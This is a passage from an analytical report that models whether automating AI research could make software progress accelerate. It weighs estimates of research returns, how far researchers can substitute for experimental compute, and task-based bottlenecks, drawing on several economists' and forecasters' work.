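If the stock of chips is fixed and staff have a weight of a third, doubling the workforce raises research effort by only a third of a doubling. The figure that has to exceed 1 is then r multiplied by the weight of labour, or 0.95 × 0.33 = 0.31. The first calculation, with staff alone, was about four times too high for this purpose because it included progress that came from the researchers' growing supply of compute. The correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which means extra researchers can always make up for some of the missing compute. If they are worse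 substitutes than this, the loop is even weaker.

The next table repeats the calculation for four rates of algorithmic progress.

| Software progress per year | r, staff only | r, staff and compute | Returns to labour with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| 60-fold | 4.82 | 3.56 | 1.17 |

With compute fixed, only the 60-fold rate exceeds the threshold, and that rate describes catch-up. The same correction lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.63, and they conclude that all of their estimates fall below 1.

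Ho and Whitfill's weight for compute is uncertain. It relies on the argument that in a competitive market an input's share of spending matches its contribution to output, because a company would otherwise make more progress by moving money between salaries and chips. They read OpenAI's 2024 budget as $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, including their equity and defining research more broadly raises the share to about 75%. They use the average of the two figures. Epoch AI's other estimate of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, $5 billion, would raise the share to nearly 90% with the same salaries, giving labour even less weight.

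Compute has kept growing quickly since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that total compute spending was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Any estimate from this period that counts only researchers will have the same problem.

### Arguments over the data

Ho and Whitfill think the existing data are too weak to settle whether r is above 1. A count of papers about language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe a great deal to work in computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would bring in many that have nothing to do with language models. Counting only the staff and compute of one company leaves out the academic research the company draws on.

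Omissions of this kind probably make estimates of r too low. Academic research has grown more slowly than the leading AI companies, so including it would reduce the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate. Erdil and colleagues similarly argue that in new fields, a narrow measure of effort starts from a small base and often grows much faster than a broad one. Ho and Whitfill mention the possible reply that outside ideas may contribute little because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the largest models.

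Ho and Whitfill lack yearly data on research output, so they assume that software has improved at a constant rate. They consider the evidence for this weak, and reasoning models may have sped progress up. They also regard some of the fitted values as unrealistic, such as the median λ of 1.41 in the computer vision estimate by Erdil and colleagues, which is well above the usual ceiling of 1. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone, and would prefer controlled experiments to more analysis of the same records.

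Eth and Davidson, who think r is probably above 1, reply that many estimates assume 3-fold progress per year, which they consider too low. Ho now agrees, but he also thinks that part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, which would make estimates of r too high. On balance, he considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, though still possible.

Davidson and Houlden also dispute how much past progress depended on growing compute. They think the experiments that matter most are about as large as the training run for a leading model. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies still can't run more experiments of that size. If so, the extra compute did less for software than its share of spending suggests. As evidence for the opposite view, Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates. This may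 be because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms, in which case software might improve more slowly if hardware stopped improving.

The two sides' corrections are closer in size than their conclusions suggest. Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 4 to 1.7, a cut of 58%, in two steps that allow for fixed compute and fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill's correction is a cut of 67%. Using it in Davidson and Houlden's calculation would lower their final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.9. Most of the remaining gap comes from the earlier steps, where Davidson and Houlden nearly triple the computer vision estimate to account for more capable models and better post-training.

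## Whether more researchers can make up for fixed experimental compute

A company that automates its AI research could soon have a thousand times as many researchers, but it would still run its experiments on roughly the same chips. If researchers are worse substitutes for compute than Ho and Whitfill's correction assumes, even a high r will not keep the loop accelerating. Some models omit this problem. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not cover the conditions under which a shortage of experimental compute would prevent an explosion.

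### One formula for researchers and experiments

Economists usually combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

R = [γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

E is experimental compute and L is the number of researchers, human and AI. Each is measured relative to its starting level, so E, L and R all begin at 1. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and equals compute's initial share of research spending if the company divides its budget efficiently. Doubling both inputs always doubles R, but the effect of doubling only one depends on σ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

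Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes. Suppose a team needs to choose a learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step of training. It can train the model fifty times with different settings, or its researchers can save compute by studying a few small runs and working out a good setting from those.

Two inputs are complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1. For example, testing whether a new design still works at the size of a leading model requires training a large model with it. Adding ten researchers to check the code doesn't reduce the number of chips that run needs.

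AI research includes both kinds of work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expects some improvements to post-training and to running finished models to be cheap to test. A company may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it knows whether a new pre-training method works. A single σ for the whole field averages over these cases, and the average can change as companies change what they work on.

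### Three conditions for acceleration

Whitfill and Wu put the CES formula into the Jones equation, hold compute fixed and let AI researchers do the work of human ones, so that L grows in proportion to S. To derive their conditions, consider what 1% more software does to the growth rate, k R^λ / S^β. Harder ideas lower the rate by β percent. The larger workforce raises it by λw percent, where w is the percentage increase in R from 1% more researchers:

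w = (1−γ)L^ρ / [γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]

Growth accelerates as long as λw is greater than β. As L grows with E fixed, w approaches a value that depends on σ.

| σ | w in the long run | Condition for acceleration | The same condition with φ = 1 − β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 1 | λ > β | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | 1 − γ | (1 − γ)λ > β | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | 0 | β < 0 | φ > 1 |

If σ is above 1, researchers eventually account for nearly all of research effort, and the usual condition, r > 1, applies. If σ is 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1, a condition that Ho and Whitfill's estimates do not meet.

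When σ is below 1, the condition is much harder to meet. Each new batch of AI researchers adds less to R than the last, until adding more has almost no effect. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, in which case even a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion. The evidence suggests that β is positive. The fit to the Stockfish record, for instance, gave a value of 0.48.

These conditions describe the long run, and they are the same for a σ of 0.99 as for a σ of 0.1. Over the first few years, though, a σ of 0.99 would be almost indistinguishable from a σ of 1.

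### The ceiling on research effort

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. What remains of the formula is a ceiling:

maximum R = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)) × E

The table shows how research effort approaches the ceiling when compute and labour have equal weights and compute is fixed.

| Researchers multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
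|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 17 | 32 |
| 1 million | 2.0 | 5.0 | 88 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 512 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by ten brings R most of the way to its ceiling, but at σ = 0.9, even multiplying it by a million brings R to less than a fifth of its ceiling. The ceiling also depends heavily on γ. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, the three ceilings fall from 2, 5 and 512 to 1.5, 2.6 and 38.

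Duplicated work lowers the gain further: with λ at 0.5, a fivefold increase in R makes progress only 2.2 times faster.

A loop that fades can still produce a large burst of progress. Suppose that software triples every year before automation, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5 (so r is 1.2), and that compute and labour have equal weights. Automation then multiplies the number of researchers by 1,000 at once, and after that the workforce grows with S. In every row below, the pace of progress jumps at the start and then falls. The table covers the period until it returns to its pre-automation level.

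| σ | Speed-up at the start | Years until the old pace returns | Software improvement by then | Years it would have taken without automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 2.3-fold | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 times | 1.1 | 6.5-fold | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 times | 2.1 | 136-fold | 4.5 |
| 1 | 7.9 times | 4.0 | 31,600-fold | 9.4 |

Automation saves about two months at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.9, it produces four and a half years of progress in about two years, although self-sustaining acceleration is impossible at both values.

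### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more it buys depends on how well compute can replace researchers. With the CES formula, this becomes

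ln(E/L) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. If the relative price of labour doubles and companies respond by doubling compute per researcher, σ is 1. A larger response means a σ above 1.

The estimated slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data. On this evidence, researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

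Whitfill and Wu then tried another version, because the experiments a company needs may grow along with its models. They replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments on the scale of the company's largest training runs. That number is xE/T, where T is training compute and x allows for learning from smaller runs. For example, if researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. The equation gains a term for training compute:

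ln(E/L) = σ ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

The new estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 when data uncertainty is included). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

The same behaviour can support both results. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and a company buys six times as much compute per researcher. That response implies a σ of about 2.6. But if the company's largest training runs have also become six times bigger, each near-frontier experiment costs three times as much, and the company still runs the same number per researcher. Experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, but the company has not substituted researchers for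 them, which implies a σ of zero.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The data for raw compute are somewhat better, but adding training compute to the equation changed the slope enormously, which should not have happened if the raw-compute version were correct.

The authors had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments and other research used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* likewise finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, using the wrong one does not affect the estimates, because the regression's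 constant term absorbs the error. If the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The near-frontier estimate is especially vulnerable to error. It is meant to capture the effect of changing the number of near-frontier experiments, but assuming a fixed ratio of research to training compute keeps that number constant.

The wage data are partly guesswork too. Financial statements cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The other wage estimates come from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. The staff counts include people who do no research, and the data on which chips each company was renting are guesses. Most of the variation in the data comes from companies growing over time, so anything else that changed over the same years could distort the slope.

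The authors repeated the analysis in several ways, and the near-frontier estimate stayed close to or below zero. The raw-compute estimate was less stable, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is about one standard error below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, that value would cap research effort at roughly 325 times its starting level. Both authors also contributed to the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

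### The argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI lacked good data on AI research, so it drew on estimates from other industries. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. The example above gives a similar result, a 6.5-fold improvement at σ = 0.7.

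Tom Davidson responds to this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He has heard that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights on compute and researchers, even an unlimited number of researchers could then make progress at most about 2 times faster at the low end of this range and about 100 times faster at the high end.

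Davidson considers most of that range too low for AI. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could improve every part of a company's software, design much better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop unpromising ones early, while a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1.

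That judgement relies on intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and not everyone in the field shares it. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. If those guesses are the ceiling on the speed-up, and compute and labour have equal weights, they imply a σ between 0.5 and 0.81, which is entirely below Davidson's range.

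Davidson also doubts that the manufacturing data can support such a long extrapolation. In a typical study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5, but it doesn't show that the true ceiling is higher, because the CES formula could be wrong in either direction so far outside the data.

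Estimates of σ tend to be higher when they cover longer periods, and Cobb-Douglas, with σ at 1, describes long-run economic growth well. One explanation, which Davidson takes from Jones, is that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks, but they would still have to find out which new methods work, which may itself take experiments.

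The history of AI provides a further argument against a σ of 0.7 for raw compute. The CES formula treats its two inputs alike, so a shortage of researchers should also limit the value of extra compute. At σ = 0.7, each hundredfold increase in compute per researcher should cut the ratio of compute spending to wages to about a seventh of its previous level. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and the number of researchers has grown far more slowly. Yet leading companies spend more on research compute than on salaries. The estimate of 2.58 came from essentially this pattern.

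The argument loses its force if software progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because their number has hardly risen. Davidson replies that the number the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed down, and it didn't.

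That reply is a good argument against a σ near zero. If extra researchers contributed nothing without more near-frontier experiments, research effort would have stagnated or fallen, and with a positive β software growth would have slowed. The reply is a weaker argument against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers was rising at the same time. At that value, ten times as many researchers raise R 2.4-fold, which could have hidden a growing shortage of experiments. Better extrapolation from small runs could also have hidden it. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, but a rising x would increase the number of useful experiments without new chips.

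### Making each experiment cheaper or more useful

The ceiling is proportional to E, so anything that makes a given amount of compute more useful for experiments raises the ceiling, but adding copies of the same researcher does not.

Davidson points out that if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same compute. Doubling S then doubles both the AI workforce and the effective supply of experiments. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles R whatever the value of σ, so R is proportional to S again and the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1. If this is right, complementarity between researchers and experiments would not prevent an explosion.

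For this to work, the compute needed per experiment has to fall as quickly as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Experiments mostly involve training models, while AI researchers are trained models that the company runs, and the efficiency of training and of running models may improve at different rates. Suppose each doubling of S reduces the compute needed per experiment by a factor of only 1.41. If σ is below 1, the slower improvement limits progress in the long run, and r has to exceed 2.

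Experiments also won't need less compute if they have to keep up with the largest models. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to experiment on models of a fixed ability, but a company that keeps using all its training compute for its best model will have a more capable model to test ideas for. Whitfill and Wu note that the gain then cancels out of the ratio of research compute to training compute. The company could avoid this by keeping its target fixed for a while and reducing the compute needed for models of the same ability. It would gain more and more copies of its AI researchers during that time, but they would not get smarter.

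Counting these software gains also lowers the raw-compute estimate of σ. In the earlier example, the price of compute halved and compute per researcher rose sixfold. If software efficiency doubled over the same period, the price of effective compute fell to a quarter and effective compute per researcher rose twelvefold, so σ would be about 1.8 instead of 2.6. This adjustment moves any estimate above 1 closer to 1, but never below it.

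A company can also move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, since both use the same kind of hardware. As software improves, the same number of AI researchers can run on fewer chips, which frees the rest for experiments. The gain is limited by the share of research chips that run AI researchers at first. If that share is half, moving nearly all of those chips to experiments can at most double E.

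More skilled researchers could get more out of each experiment. The manufacturing estimates cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their skill. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to imagine that everyone at their company was as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, even an unlimited number of median researchers would increase research effort only fivefold. If the guess is anywhere near right, more skilled researchers must help in ways that additional median researchers can't, such as by picking out the experiments worth running.

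Forecasters call this ability research taste. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), further gains in automated coding matter less and less because experimental compute runs short. The model's fastest takeoffs come mostly from better taste, and they depend on whether the value of each experiment rises faster than new ideas get harder to find. In this report's notation, if each doubling of S multiplies the value of an experiment by 2^q, growth can keep accelerating even with σ below 1, provided qλ > β.

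Companies might also turn to research that needs less compute. Davidson argues that there are several routes to much better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments or building better tools around existing models, and that only one of them has to avoid the compute bottleneck. One of the forecasters behind the *AI Futures* model expects a somewhat faster takeoff for a similar reason. But a route that needs little compute would speed up progress only briefly if it soon ran out of improvements.

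Davidson concludes that compute probably won't block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He says his range for ρ makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula gives a sizeable difference well before that, since a thousandfold increase in researchers raises research effort 32-fold if ρ is 0 and about 10-fold if ρ is −0.2.

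### Measuring substitution directly

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can avoid most of the large runs. But checking a method at the scale of a leading model takes as much compute as training one, so few organisations could do it.

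Cunningham and colleagues would randomly give some teams more people and others more compute. Since this is expensive, they suggest using AI researchers instead of human ones. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Doubling one input may reveal very little about σ, however. With equal weights and fixed compute, twice as many researchers raise research effort by 38% if σ is 0.7 and by 41% if σ is 1. No survey of managers could detect that difference, and it would be hard to detect in a field experiment. With a hundred times as many researchers, research effort rises 3.7-fold if σ is 0.7 and 10-fold if σ is 1. Only AI researchers are cheap enough for a test on that scale, so the most informative version of the experiment has only recently become possible.

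Two studies from 2026 measure parts of the problem. In one, METR had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds. Even with runs this short, experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. This pattern would appear if labour and compute were complements, because when labour becomes very cheap, most spending goes to the compute it can't replace. But METR gave the agents constant access to 32 powerful chips and thinks they used them wastefully, so the figure is weak evidence about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

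A small-scale result from the same contest carried over to much larger models. Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model during training, was invented for NanoGPT, and developers have since adopted it widely.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute good judgement can save. AI models were given eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing pre-training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

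The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the human baseline's score with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result carried over to a company's own research, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise the ceiling at σ = 0.7 from 5 to about 12, and each further doubling of the multiplier would double the ceiling.

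The effect may be smaller in practice. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and none of the tasks required a training run anywhere near the size of a leading model's. When they ignored compute and compared only the final scores, they found no acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026. The multiplier also applies to experiments run one after another on a single chip. A larger cluster lets researchers run more experiments at once, but it doesn't give them more rounds of learning from earlier results.

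## Research that is only partly automated

As long as people still do part of AI research, they can slow the automated part, just as a shortage of compute for experiments can.

### The task model

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats research as a large set of tasks, such as obtaining materials, running experiments, analysing data and solving mathematical problems. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others.

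Let f be the automation share, the fraction of tasks that AI can do. L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents. If people and AI each spread their effort evenly over their own tasks, research effort follows a version of the CES formula in which the weights depend on f:

R = [f^(1/σ) X^ρ + (1−f)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ below 1 and unlimited AI labour, R approaches a ceiling:

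maximum R = L / (1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI does 90% of the tasks, researchers can give each remaining task ten times as much attention as before. If σ is close to zero, research effort can rise at most tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the abundant output of the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage of human work, and the ceiling is 10 squared, or 100. With the same σ and 99% of the tasks automated, each human task gets 100 times as much attention and the ceiling is 10,000, so going from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling by the same factor of 100 as automating the first 90%.

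The table gives research effort as a multiple of its level without AI, with σ at 0.5.

| AI labour relative to human labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 100 | 9,900 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

A single jump in automation therefore speeds up research by a limited factor, and the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. Continuing automation can have a larger effect. In a case that Aghion and colleagues consider, machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks every year. A constant number of researchers then works on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows exponentially without population growth.

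This result relies on a growing stock of machines. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour can grow only through better software.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Karthik Tadepalli adapts the task model to fixed compute in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Capability, f, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can already do. A new model that writes better code with the same inference compute counts as a gain in efficiency, because AI was already writing code.

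Both depend on the software level, S, which in this model is an index of AI technology with no unit of its own:

X = cS^η and 1 − f = S^(−μ)

A 1% rise in S produces η% more AI labour from the same chips and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. That share never reaches zero, so the model does not cover fully automated research.

Research effort is subject to two ceilings. It can't exceed the total supply of labour, L + X, which eventually grows in proportion to S^η. It also can't exceed the ceiling set by the human tasks, which grows in proportion to S^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run R keeps pace with whichever ceiling rises more slowly. Software's growth rate is k R^λ / S^β, so it keeps rising only if λ times the smaller of the two exponents is greater than β. This gives two conditions:

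- Efficiency returns: λη/β > 1
- Capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency condition is r > 1, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability condition becomes easier to meet as σ rises towards 1, because the tasks done by humans are then less of a bottleneck for the others.

The table above also shows that increasing AI labour and automating more tasks each add little to research effort without the other. If AI labour grows from 1,000 to 1 million times human labour while AI can do only 90% of the tasks, research effort rises only from 93 to 100, because humans must still do the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with slow productivity growth often take up a rising share of the economy. If AI learns to do 99% of the tasks but AI labour stays at ten times human labour, research effort stays at 11, because the same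 AI labour is spread over more tasks. When ideas get harder to find, a fixed workforce cannot sustain exponential growth, even if most of the workers are AI.

These conditions apply to the long run. If AI labour is plentiful and the human tasks are the bottleneck, more capable AI can speed up progress for a while even when efficiency returns are below 1. The acceleration ends when AI labour becomes the scarce input.

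### Estimating the two returns

S has no unit, so nobody can measure η, μ and β separately. But if past growth was steady, each of the two ratios follows from growth rates, in the same way as r. The rates here are continuous, so a rate of 0.92 a year means growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates. One counts for half of the average and comes from a study of models with publicly available weights. The study uses prices to infer the decline in inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. After an adjustment for better hardware, the compute fell 3.2-fold a year, a rate of 1.17. Three estimates of training efficiency make up the other half. The weighted average is 0.92. Staff at leading AI companies has grown at a rate of about 0.86, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, barely above the threshold.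 The inference estimate alone would give 1.36.

No complete list of AI research tasks exists, so the capability estimate is indirect and relies on time horizons, which METR measures. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs.

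How much a longer horizon raises the automation share depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k) above some length. METR's tasks give a k of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work, because 2^(−1.31) is 0.40.

Multiplying 1.31, 0.46 and 1.93 gives the rate at which software progress shrinks the human-only share, about 1.16 a year. Dividing this rate by 1 − σ and by the growth of research staff gives the capability returns. They are 3.45 when σ is 0.61, a value from Epoch AI's model of the wider economy. On these figures, the cost of running AI limits the loop more than the tasks AI can't do.

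### Task length and missing experiments

The capability estimate assumes that only length makes a task difficult, so that at any given time AI can do every task below the horizon and none above it. In real research, deciding which line of work to abandon may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a week of routine programming. Unlike ordinary research, METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope and involve little outside context. If AI handles short, messy tasks badly, its horizon can grow quickly while people still do much of the research.

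The data on long tasks are thin, too. Tadepalli fits the tail to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including tasks of more than one hour lowers k to 0.52. Each doubling of the horizon then automates only 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. That would still pass the test, but nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. If σ were also near zero, capability returns would be about 0.5.

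Leaving out experimental compute matters even more. Tadepalli calculates from Ho and Whitfill's figures that counting it alongside staff raises the growth rate of research effort to 1.15. This lowers efficiency returns to 0.80 and capability returns to about 2.6. If the supply of experimental compute then stops growing, Ho and Whitfill's correction multiplies both returns by labour's weight of one third, giving about 0.3 and 0.9. Both conditions therefore fail if experiments need as much compute as before.

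Tadepalli presents the work as a theory of what AI labour can contribute, and acknowledges that it leaves out superhuman research taste. The model treats an AI that chooses experiments better than any person as only more efficient at that task. It still assumes that, within each task, enough mediocre researchers can replace an outstanding one.

### Low-hanging fruit

In the task model, AI keeps doing its share of the work for as long as research continues. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead starts from the observation that AI agents often improve an algorithm quickly and then get stuck. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only a fraction h of the tree.

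If x is spending on people, y is spending on agents, and u and v are their picking rates, then

apples remaining = h e^(−ux−vy) + (1−h) e^(−ux)

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the tree and pick five times as fast as people for the same money. People have already picked half of the apples at every height, so 30% of the original apples remain within the agents' reach and 20% remain above it. The company runs agents until only 5% remain within reach. At that point a dollar spent on agents picks as many apples as a dollar spent on people, because people are a fifth as fast but can reach all of the remaining 25%, which is five times as many apples. The agents have halved the number of apples left, which would have taken people as much work as they had already done.

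After that, it is better to switch back to people, who reduce what is left at the same percentage rate as before. The agents have moved progress forward without permanently speeding it up. Running the same agents again achieves little, so if one agent can match a month of human work, two agents won't necessarily match two months. Cunningham and Shetty's two loose estimates of what agents could add in March 2026 are about a week and about a month of professional work.

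Much of their evidence comes from small language models. In one experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that worked, which together cut training time by about 11%. In the NanoGPT contest, two improvements by AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of training time, while Muon, which people invented, saved 21%. These results date from early 2026 or before. In Jaffe and Sherburn's more recent tests, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than the best human expert, which suggests that agents can now do better, at least on tasks with quick feedback.

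A taller robot can reach new apples, and in the same way each new generation of models brings another burst of progress. Agents could sustain an acceleration without people if each improvement between generations were larger than the one before. This depends on how many apples hang just above the current reach. Suppose that extending the reach by 1% of the tree's height exposes 2% of the apples, and that picking those apples extends the next generation's reach by 1.2%. The steps then grow with each generation. If the apples were half as dense, the next step would be only 0.6% and the process would fade.

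Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept, and nobody has measured how the improvements are distributed. They suspect that pre-training, where ideas are expensive to test, has relatively few easy improvements left for agents. The model also leaves out the cost of running agents, which is the tighter limit in Tadepalli's estimates.

### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe are also temporary. They can happen when AI improves only one of two processes that training depends on. As that process gets cheaper, it accounts for a smaller share, w, of the total compute cost, so improving it by another 1% does less for training as a whole. If the Jones equation describes research on that process, and AI does all of it, their condition for overall acceleration becomes

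λw > β + (1 − w)

When w is 1, this is the usual condition, λ > β. As w falls, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r is 2. If the process that AI can improve starts at 90% of the cost, the left side is 0.54 and the right side is 0.40, so progress accelerates. By the time that process is about twice as efficient, its share of the cost has fallen to 81% and the acceleration ends. Training as a whole has become less than twice as efficient by then, even though r was well above 1 throughout. Efficiency continues to improve towards its tenfold limit, but at a falling rate.

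The spurt would continue if AI began to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures.

### How much the slowest tasks matter

Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, two of the three economists who developed the 2017 task model, both emphasise the tasks that are hard to speed up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones calculates how much faster a fixed research budget could produce progress. In the main example, σ is 0.5 and machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending.

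| What improves | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the tasks machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive at all the tasks they do now | 2.25 times |
| They also take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| They also take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

On these assumptions, progress can become ten times faster only if machines take over about half of the tasks people now do, however capable the machines are. If they take over 80%, a tenfold rise in their productivity is enough. Wider automation therefore matters more than extreme ability at a few tasks.

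The value of 0.5 for σ has some empirical support. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found about this value in the median field. But they measured differences among people in research teams, which may be a poor guide to what happens when machines do the work. Benjamin Jones also argues from experience that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much.

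Charles Jones and his co-authors made a similar point about the whole economy in 2017. Computers had become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth had not accelerated. Like power plants, some essential processes may also run into physical limits that even a superintelligent AI could not remove. Jones and Christopher Tonetti continued this work in a 2026 paper subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

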